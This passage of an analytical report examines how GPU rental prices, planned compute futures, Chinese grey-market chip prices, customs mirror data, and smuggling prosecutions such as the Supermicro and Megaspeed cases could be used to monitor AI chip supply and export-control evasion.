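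SemiAnalysis also names image and video generation, particularly Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance. This explanation has weaker support. It offers no usage figures for either, and Google owns so many chips that its image generator may not have added any demand for rented H100s. The growing use of open models such as Kimi K2.5 is a more plausible explanation, because anyone can run them on rented hardware.

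On the supply side, memory became much more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach about four times (LPDDR5) and five times (DDR5) their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the added cost of memory, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. Unlike the memory prices, the number of cancelled clusters is not well documented. A server that a company decided against buying in January would probably not have been available to rent by February. Higher memory prices therefore explain the immediate shortage less well than they explain why providers expected it to last, though that expectation could still raise the price of a one-year lease right away.

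The evidence for higher demand is therefore stronger than the evidence for lost supply. SemiAnalysis thinks both contributed, but how much each contributed is unknown.

### Do prices jump when new models come out?

Tunguz writes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or at the same time as a jump in the B200 price, and he attributes this to newer models needing newer chips. If he were right, an unexplained jump with no release nearby would be a clue to a hidden project.

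Major releases are so frequent that price jumps could follow them by chance. Suppose there were ten releases between September 2025 and late April 2026, a period of about 33 weeks, and that a jump counts as a match if it comes within two weeks after a release. If the releases were evenly spaced, those windows would cover about 60% of the period, and three jumps at random times would all match a release about one time in five. The study of arms makers and embargoes addressed this problem by repeating its analysis hundreds of times with the event dates shifted. Tunguz marks the release dates on a price chart but makes no such comparison.

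The timing of the largest jump is also a problem for his explanation. He links the surge to GPT-5.5, whose long context window, he says, needs the memory of a Blackwell chip. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, but the price had been climbing since early March. Developers need chips before they launch a model, so prices could rise in advance. But if a jump before, during or after a release counts as support, the theory is almost impossible to disprove.

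Tunguz also interprets the rise in the B200's hourly premium over the older H200, to $1.80, as a sign that older chips lose value when new models arrive. Later Ornn figures don't support this, since H200 rents rose 160% from January to October, compared with 120% for the B200.

Tunguz's claim that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days is hard to reconcile with the H100's history, in which contract prices rose while the composite stayed flat. Both could be true, because freely moving spot prices may lead contract prices while posted on-demand prices lag behind them. An early-warning system would therefore need to track spot and on-demand prices separately. Tunguz acknowledges that supply shocks matter and that the correlation is imperfect, and new models may well raise demand. On this evidence, though, model release dates are a poor guide to which price jumps need another explanation.

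### The planned futures market

Companies that own or rent chips would like protection against such swings. CME plans to offer it through futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later month. The contracts would settle in cash. One side would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index, and neither would deliver computing time.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one futures contract for the H100 and one for the B200. Each covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip running for an average month, and traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months. Suppose a neocloud will have 1,000 H100s free next June and sells 1,000 June contracts at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the index then settles at $2.10, the neocloud receives $292,000, which offsets its lost income if its own rents have also fallen by $0.40.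 But if it rents by the year and the index follows on-demand prices, the two may move by different amounts, as they did in early 2026.

Futures prices for later months would be the most valuable product for outsiders. CME Group (2026) promises insight into future AI spending. Silicon Data and the prediction-market company Kalshi already publish forward curves, or estimates of future rents, but a busy futures market would add the judgement of many traders with money at stake. If the price for one month rose suddenly while the others did not change, that would suggest traders expected a temporary shortage.

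US law lets an exchange list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and the CFTC doubts that chip rentals are standardised and actively traded enough to meet that test. In its August request for comment, it asked whether a cloud provider could move an index by changing its own posted price, by shifting chips to or from a marketplace, or by refusing to trade while the index maker took measurements. Each one-cent move in the index changes the value of a contract by $7.30, so someone holding 50,000 contracts would gain $365,000 for each cent the index moved in their favour. Changing the advertised price of a few hundred chips might cost far less. The CFTC also asked whether it should allow a contract that settles on data it can't observe or verify.

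Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the index maker Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indices of on-demand and short-term rentals would very probably face manipulation because they are based on so few deals. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports his comments and a warning from Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, that related companies could trade with one another to create an impression of demand. Bahou has a commercial reason to criticise, because Compute Desk and Nodal Exchange announced rival futures in September, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). His argument is still consistent with how thin the short-term market became in early 2026, when almost nothing was left to rent.

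The planned market also has few fully independent participants. CME's venture arm, DRW and the trading firm Jump all invested in Silicon Data in August. DRW intends to trade the contracts, and Jump plans to act as a market maker, continuously offering to buy and sell them. These ties make outside checks on the index's data more important, though they don't show that anyone would manipulate the index.

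CME had planned to launch its compute futures on 5 October 2026. In August its chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the length of the CFTC's review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). On 21 September, the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review to 9 November (金融界, 2026, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*). By late October, more than 100 people and organisations had answered the request for comment (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

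On 4 November, CME agreed to wait another 60 days, provided no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. The new period ends on 8 January 2027, counting from 9 November. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites the Financial Times as saying that trading will start in early 2027 at the earliest and that the CFTC plans more meetings with index makers. Intercontinental Exchange's planned futures on Ornn's index had no approval by November either.

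### What the regulator would learn from traders' positions

If trading begins, the CFTC will be able to see much more of it than the public can. Under the agency's general rules for futures, brokers and clearing firms report large positions every day, and the agency can require a trader to disclose its line of business and who owns and controls its account. The law restricts the agency from publishing individual traders' positions. The public gets a weekly report that totals positions by type of trader and covers only markets with at least 20 large traders.

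A secret project that wanted to lock in the price of 100,000 H100s before renting them for a year would have to buy 100,000 contracts for each of the 12 months. These 1.2 million contracts would be worth about $2.2 billion at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The public might notice the price and the number of open contracts rising. Position reports, unlike rental indices, could identify the buyer to the CFTC and show which months it was buying for. The CFTC could also discover that accounts at several brokers had the same owner.

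A careful project could easily avoid this. A project with a fixed-price lease has no price risk to insure against, and one that already owns its chips pays no rent. A project could also make a private agreement with a bank. The bank might then buy futures to cover its own risk, and the futures report would name the bank. The CFTC collects records of many such private agreements, but it would have to link the project's agreement to the bank's futures. Because the contracts settle in cash, someone can also hold a large position as a bet on the price of H100s without ever renting one.

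In its request for comment, the CFTC also asks whether a futures exchange should have to arrange to share information with every cloud provider and marketplace whose prices enter the index. Depending on the terms, such an arrangement might let investigators trace an unusual price to particular rentals and their tenants. But it would cover only the deals used in the index, which probably would not include a contract for 24,000 chips over five years.

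## Resale markets and the price of restricted chips in China

Owners can sell AI chips as well as rent them out. In the ordinary second-hand market, a data-centre operator offers surplus servers through a broker or an online marketplace, usually as complete machines with eight chips each. Sellers sometimes give their reasons for selling, which a rental index doesn't include. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Owners then began offering thousands of B300s that they had bought for data centres with Chinese tenants. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, attributed the surge to the rule, and that one seller had given GPU Mart the same reason.

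### An open trade in restricted chips

China has a resale market for chips that the United States bars from sale there. Supplying them from abroad breaks American law, but buying and selling them within China is legal if the import tariffs have been paid, according to lawyers who spoke to the Financial Times for its July 2025 investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Sellers inside China therefore have little need to hide, and reporters have been collecting their prices since 2023.

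The premium over American prices has varied widely. In June 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen asked $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). Reports from 2024 showed little premium. By July 2025, a rack of eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% more than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

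The price of an eight-chip B300 server then rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 and 22 million by early December, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post and others. The December price is about $3.3 million at 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by a conversion in Mint's November article *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*.

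The premium also depends on the American price used for comparison. The South China Morning Post cites American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million for similar servers, which makes the Chinese price roughly three to four times as high. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in a Washington Post report that The Insider's *WP* summarises, estimates the American price at $500,000 to $600,000, which makes the Chinese price about six times as high.

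### Estimating quantities from advertisements

Some advertisements state quantities as well as prices. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, 57 of them for servers and 75 for single cards. Grunewald and Fist ran automated searches and checked each result by hand.

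On one of the three sites, some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips, in line with the paper's figure of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Most of that total is extrapolated to sellers who never stated their stock. The averages may be too high for those sellers, because dealers with large stocks have more reason to advertise the number.

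The stated numbers may also be false. Dealers can exaggerate to attract buyers, and Grunewald and Fist think some listings are fake or offer counterfeit goods. Listings are difficult to check because, according to The Insider, sellers in Shenzhen show the chips only to customers who pay in advance.

Several dealers can also advertise the same chips. One Shenzhen trader had to phone his suppliers before he could quote the Washington Post a price, so he was probably offering someone else's stock. If five such dealers each list the same 1,000 chips in one importer's warehouse, the listings add up to 5,000. The Shanghai Metals Market report *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts* describes a large Chinese cloud company that began asking for customs papers and proof of ownership because it was often unclear who owned the servers on offer.

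Other errors make the count too low. Large buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers, without using advertisements. A count of stock on one date also doesn't give annual sales, since 100,000 chips could be a month's supply or the unsold remainder of a year's imports. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that the trade exists, and the listings are convincing evidence of that.

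Grunewald and Fist use a separate model to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China each year. It multiplies uncertain factors, such as the number of vendors and the chips each sells in a year, separately for smuggling through many small purchases and through fewer large ones. The model repeatedly draws a value for each factor from a plausible range, then weights and combines the two results. The median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips would then make up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

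Multiplying uncertain numbers quickly produces such wide ranges. Suppose the best guesses are 100 vendors and 1,000 chips per vendor, and each is probably right to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the estimated total of 100,000 chips is probably right only to within a factor of 4.7, so the true total is probably between 21,000 and 470,000.

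The model also depends heavily on what journalists happen to uncover. In October 2023, the same authors had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Reporters then found much larger deals, and the later median estimate was 11 times as high. The model can't independently confirm the press reports, because they are its main input.

### The Financial Times investigation

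The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington barred the H20 in April 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Distributors in three Chinese provinces sold B200s, H100s and H200s during that period. The newspaper had better evidence than advertisements: sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals.

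At the prices the newspaper reported, $1 billion would have bought between 16,000 and 19,000 chips if all of it had been spent on B200 racks, but the actual mix of products is unknown. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, which doesn't contradict the sales figure.

A contract is stronger evidence than a listing because two parties have agreed on a quantity and a price. But an importer may sell a server to a distributor under one contract, and the distributor may sell it to the final buyer under another, so adding up contracts can count the same server twice. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* warns that its evidence on diverted shipments probably includes some of the same chips as its evidence on resale inside China.

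### What the price gap measures

Prices might reveal changes in smuggling without anyone having to count chips. Suppose a smuggler buys a server abroad at price P, spends c on getting it into China, and loses it to the authorities with probability q. If c also includes payment for the legal risk, the smuggler breaks even when:

(1 − q) × Chinese price = P + c

and therefore:

Chinese price = (P + c) ÷ (1 − q)

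If smugglers compete freely and the last server sold in China was a smuggled one, the market price should settle where smugglers break even, because a higher price would attract more smugglers and a lower one would make some stop. For a server that costs $550,000 abroad and $50,000 to smuggle, with a 10% chance of seizure, the Chinese price is about $667,000, a premium of 21%. Raising the chance of seizure to 25% brings the price to $800,000 and the premium to 45%.

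A narrowing gap could therefore mean that enforcement has weakened, but weaker demand or more legal supply could have the same effect. If the easiest routes can carry only so many chips, smuggling becomes more expensive as it expands. When Chinese buyers want fewer smuggled chips, the costliest shipments stop first and the gap narrows. (If every extra server cost the same to smuggle, lower demand would reduce the number smuggled but leave the gap unchanged until smuggling stopped altogether.)

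| Cause of a narrower gap | Chips smuggled | Legal supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker enforcement | More | Same or less |
| Weaker Chinese demand | Fewer | Same or less |
| More legal supply | Fewer | More |

The premium on restricted chips in China was small in 2024, when enforcement was weak. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. But demand for older chips was weak too. In September 2024, Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Smuggling can't make chips cheaper, so the cost of bringing in another A100 wasn't setting that rent. More likely, the chips were already in China and their owners were competing for customers.

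By April 2025, some Chinese data centres were reselling idle graphics cards, and reportedly fewer than 20% of the chips in such centres were in use (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*). The market for smuggled chips quietened that summer, apparently because Nvidia announced that legal H20 sales would resume.

Rising prices are just as ambiguous, because they can reflect tighter supply or stronger demand. Industry sources cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (April 2026) attributed the increase to both a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

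The formula also assumes that new smugglers can enter freely, which the prices of late 2026 make hard to believe. If a B300 server cost $1 million abroad, $50,000 to smuggle and $3.3 million in China, smugglers would have to lose about two shipments in three just to break even. Before large-scale smuggling began, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that its costs would reduce the computing power a buyer got per dollar by 3% with bulk purchases and 20% with small ones, though their ranges ran up to 41% and 96%. They added that sellers might charge far more than they needed to break even. By December 2026, chips were so scarce that the gap between prices in China and abroad was probably mostly profit for the few people who still had some to sell.

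### Rents and purchase prices in autumn 2026

SMM collects Chinese quotes for AI servers on each trading day. On 21 September 2026, its highest quote for renting an eight-chip H100 server in the area around Shanghai reached 87,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. SMM counts 720 hours in a month, so the price per chip-hour is:

87,000 ÷ (8 × 720) = 15.1 yuan

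That is $2.26 at 6.67 yuan to the dollar. The average quote, 82,500 yuan a month, comes to $2.15.

The nearest American figure is Measured AI's one-year H100 price of $2.65, from May. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites data showing that one-year B200 contracts rose 22% between May and November, and that rents for older chips such as the H100 rose noticeably less. If the American H100 price did not fall over those months, it was between $2.65 and about $3.20 in November. The Chinese quote was 15% to 30% lower, even though the United States has never allowed ordinary sales of H100s to China.

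Part of the difference may come from what the prices include. The composite rental index in SMM (2026) includes value-added tax (VAT) but excludes hosting and maintenance. If the H100 quote follows the same rules, removing 13% VAT would lower it to $2.00, while adding hosting and maintenance would raise it again.

Quoted rents also understated the shortage. In early September, someone offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental and found none available. But that offer works out to $2.60 per chip-hour, still slightly below the American price.

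Purchase prices give a different result. SMM's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* recorded an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server on 15 September, and its *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* recorded one of 3.21 million the following week. These prices equal $480,000 to $510,000. In 2024, when Chinese prices were close to American ones, Chinese sellers offered servers with eight high-end chips for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*. If an H100 server still cost that much in the United States, the Chinese premium would be 60% to 70%. The US price is a large assumption, and SMM warned that a single quote could not establish the market price.

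SMM has same-day prices for the H200 in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. A single card cost 420,000 yuan (about $63,000) in Shenzhen and $53,500 in Hong Kong. Removing 13% VAT from the Shenzhen price shrinks the gap from 18% to 4%. But US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the Hong Kong price may already include the cost of evading them. The H200 has also been eligible for legal sale to approved Chinese buyers since January.

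Quotes for whole H200 servers vary too much to give a reliable price gap between Shenzhen and Hong Kong. In the week ending 24 September, they ranged from 4.05 to 6 million yuan in Shenzhen and from $693,000 to $750,000 in Hong Kong. Depending on which quotes are compared, the Shenzhen server was anywhere from 19% cheaper to 30% more expensive.

Rents and purchase prices are easiest to compare for the B300. In April, a B300 server cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, a premium of about 80%, according to The Standard. Renting one in China cost 190,000 yuan a month, or roughly $4.70 per chip-hour. American customers were then paying about $4.95 per chip-hour for the slightly older B200, according to Ornn's index. The Chinese premium on purchases apparently did not extend to rents.

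### Why the two gaps differ

Chinese customers could rent chips abroad, at least until the November rule. A Chinese data centre that charged much more than one in Malaysia would have lost customers to it, which kept Chinese rents near the world level. Buyers who wanted the machine itself inside China had no such alternative. They may have wanted it there to keep their work secret, to control their data or to avoid being cut off by a foreign provider.

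A server's purchase price also reflects what buyers expect over several years of use, while its monthly rent reflects mainly current conditions. In China, the H100 server cost 3.4 million yuan, or 39 months of rent at 87,000 yuan a month. In the United States, a B300 server cost $770,000 to $1.2 million, or 19 to 29 months of rent at the late November price of $7.19 per chip-hour reported in Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but it suggests that Chinese buyers were paying for protection against future rent increases and tighter controls.

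Fear of sanctions has the opposite effect. The Standard's sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books. Those that rent instead push up rents relative to purchase prices, so the difference between the two gaps might have been even larger without this fear.

### Making the gap a usable monitor

A useful price monitor would compare identical goods on the same day, in the same currency and without tax. Small differences in specification matter. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) found a spread of about 195,000 yuan between two quotes for similar servers with eight gaming cards, mostly because one quote excluded the memory. Completed sales would be better evidence than asking prices, but Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) cites SMM's chief AI computing analyst, Liu Xiaolei, as saying that deals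 in the Chinese market are scattered and actual prices opaque. The price outside China should come from a country where buyers can get the chip legally and so would have no reason to pay a smuggler's premium.

The monitor would also need data on quantities. A narrower price gap with more smuggled chips would point to weaker enforcement, while a narrower gap with fewer would point to weaker demand or more legal supply. Export licences could help distinguish weaker demand from more legal supply, though not all approved chips may arrive. The Insider reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026. For smuggled chips, asking the same sellers every week how soon they could deliver would give a rough guide to supply, provided they answered honestly.

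Tracking the rental price of a Chinese chip alongside those of restricted chips would help show whether demand or enforcement caused a price change, much as the study of arms makers used conflicts without an embargo for comparison. If Chinese demand for computing power falls, the rental prices of both Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's H100 should fall, whereas if smuggling becomes easier, the H100's should fall more. The test would be imperfect because the chips compete, so cheaper H100s would also lower the 910C's price.

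The price gap could have widened after the November rule even if just as many chips were crossing the border as before, so the gap alone can be misleading. The rule left Chinese companies with fewer chips to rent abroad, which gave them more reason to buy at home, and it left data centres elsewhere in Asia with chips to sell. The American rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% between late October and late November. One trader in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that the price of a B300 server there had risen from $2 million to about $3 million in two months.

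## Customs data, court cases and procurement records

Prices alone can't show how many chips reach China, so investigators also need records of the goods. Customs offices record a whole country's trade but don't publish the traders' names. Court files name people and companies, but each file covers one scheme and often appears long after the scheme began.

### Two records of one shipment

Goods traded between countries normally pass through two customs offices, each of which records what the trader declares there. Economists call the paired records mirror trade data, and a difference between them can be a sign that a trader lied in one of the declarations. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the method well known with *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). For each type of product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. Importers in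 China could save tax by declaring less than had arrived, while exporters in Hong Kong had much less reason to lie. Each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3% more evasion. The gap also tended to be larger where a closely related product had a lower tax rate, which suggests that some importers declared one product as the other.

Honest mistakes also produce gaps, so the size of a gap proves little by itself. Fisman and Wei inferred lying from the fact that the gap was larger where lying saved more money.

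With restricted chips, the exporter is the one with a reason to lie to customs. A Chinese importer who pays the tariff can lawfully resell the chips, but an accurate export declaration abroad could lead investigators to the seller. Fisman and Wei studied a similar trade, in antiques, in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009). Many countries restrict exports of antiques that can legally enter the United States. The gap between American import records and the source countries' export records was larger for more corrupt exporting countries. For toys, which exporters have no need to smuggle, the gap was unrelated to corruption.

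### Missing exports from Malaysia

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The other $3.2 billion is missing from Malaysia's export records, where smugglers would want to hide it. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling. The figures support little more than that, because honest traders could have caused part of the gap.

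One innocent explanation is that the two countries identify trading partners differently. Importing countries usually attribute goods to the country that made them, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who then sells it to a customer in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The server would then be missing from Malaysia's recorded exports to China, even though everyone had declared it honestly. The same convention complicates the smuggling explanation, because a server built in Taiwan that only passed through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese, unless the importer gave Malaysia as its origin.

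Some other differences are too small to matter much. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. Even if that added 10% to Malaysia's figure, it would account for only $60 million. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January fall into different years, but this affects only the start and end of a two-year total. Free trade zones could matter more, because a country's export statistics may omit goods that only pass through them.

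Product codes are a more serious problem. World Trade Atlas warns that the standard codes for computers and chips can't isolate AI accelerators because they cover all kinds of processors, memory and computer assemblies. The $3.8 billion could therefore include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. An exporter might also file a server under computer parts, honestly or not, which would lower one category's total and raise another's.

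On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport's free trade zone seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips that someone had falsely declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. If the importer had declared the servers correctly and they had then left for China, they would have added about $12 million to the gap. Customs links the suspected network behind the shipment to seizures worth over $25 million in at least five cases. That is less than 1% of the missing $3.2 billion, although the seizures for which the article gives dates are from 2026 and the gap is from the two years before.

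The average declared value per server would help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The 30 seized servers averaged about $400,000 each, many times the price of a typical office server. Researchers could also compare servers with unrestricted goods, as Fisman and Wei did with toys. If Chinese and Malaysian records show the same sixfold difference for hard drives and printers, the server gap probably has little to do with smuggling.

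Malaysia's imports had attracted suspicion earlier. Tom's Hardware reported from Taiwanese data that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors at $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025. But Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to take delivery before a planned American licensing rule took effect. The missing exports for two years equal only about half of those four months' imports, so most of the chips could have stayed in Malaysia even if smuggling explained the entire gap.

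### National shares

Customs records can also help locate AI chips worldwide. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records from many countries with data on domestic production. The production data matter most for China, because customs records miss the chips it makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

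Unrecorded exports are a problem for any estimate of this kind. An estimate that accepted each country's own figures would count the missing Malaysian servers twice, once as imports that stayed in Malaysia and once as imports to China. This would have little effect on the American share, but it could considerably change the shares of Malaysia and China, which hold far fewer chips.

### The Supermicro case

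In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send its servers to China without licences. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a Southeast Asian firm order servers in its own name. Prosecutors say the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to this firm, which they call Company-1, and that a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents allegedly named Company-1 as the end user.

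In the indictment, prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip. At that price, $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips.

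Scaling up from the $510 million would exaggerate the usual rate, because in those weeks the United States was about to require licences for AI chips sent to Southeast Asia. The Trump administration later scrapped the rule. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes a message in which Liaw allegedly urged Company-1 to speed up shipments before 13 May.

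The alleged cover-up shows how a physical inspection can fail. Prosecutors say the defendants placed thousands of non-working copies of servers in warehouses that Supermicro's auditors were due to visit. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the copies before a later visit by the Commerce Department. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels would have missed the substitution, which is one reason for proposals to check a chip's location electronically.

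Ting-Wei Sun, the broker among the three defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes his part in the scheme, but it doesn't prove the full $2.5 billion or anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial on 2 November. Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the servers reportedly went through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them.

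Supermicro is not a defendant. In March, it said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation. In August, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, as UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports.

Even when a smuggling case ends in a conviction, the headline sum can be well above the value of the chips that arrived. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling H100s and H200s. Prosecutors also said they had stopped about $100 million of chips from leaving. Citing the plea agreement, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 chips reached China. At $31,000 each, they would have cost around $55 million. Unlike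 customs data, the case file also records more than $50 million of bank transfers to Hao Global from companies and people with ties to China, which investigators can follow towards the buyer.

Court files cover only a few schemes. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Much of the trade also takes place where American law has limited force. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* explains. Its police have, however, charged four people and four companies with defrauding server suppliers by misrepresenting who the end users were.

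### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, came under suspicion partly because it had imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, about 50,000 fewer.

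Chips missing from a catalogue were not necessarily smuggled to China. They could have been in a warehouse, on the way to a new building or with a lawful buyer. In 2024, an American official visiting one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. The count also depends on when it was made. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block* reports that the New York Times found shipping records of more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reaching a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed between October 2025 and February 2026. At $31,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips a month. If imports had been arriving at that rate, an inspection two months before the end of the import count would have missed about 10,000 chips, even with no wrongdoing.

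Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, before those deliveries. Nvidia says the block remains in place. It has also argued that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Later that month, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba on its Entity List, which requires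 suppliers to get a licence before selling them American technology. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips. According to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the department cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, a ground that requires no proof that a company has smuggled anything.

The same month, the news site The Information alleged that a network of companies around Megaspeed had moved far more chips to China since 2023, at least 240,000 worth $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the claim. The breakdown in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia* includes all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports and another $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. But Megaspeed's imports include the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued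 on site. Unless that catalogue was wrong or the chips left afterwards, 240,000 looks more like the network's total purchases than the number smuggled. Outlook India adds that the allegations also cover Chinese customers using chips remotely in Southeast Asia, which involves no smuggling of hardware.

### Procurement and shipping records

Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases, so researchers can identify end users by name. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched these records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The institutions bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without official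 credentials.

A contract to buy a chip doesn't prove that the chip was delivered, and it may already have been in China. The search also covers very few buyers, because private companies don't have to publish their purchases. It would also miss a university that writes "AI server" in a contract without naming the chip.

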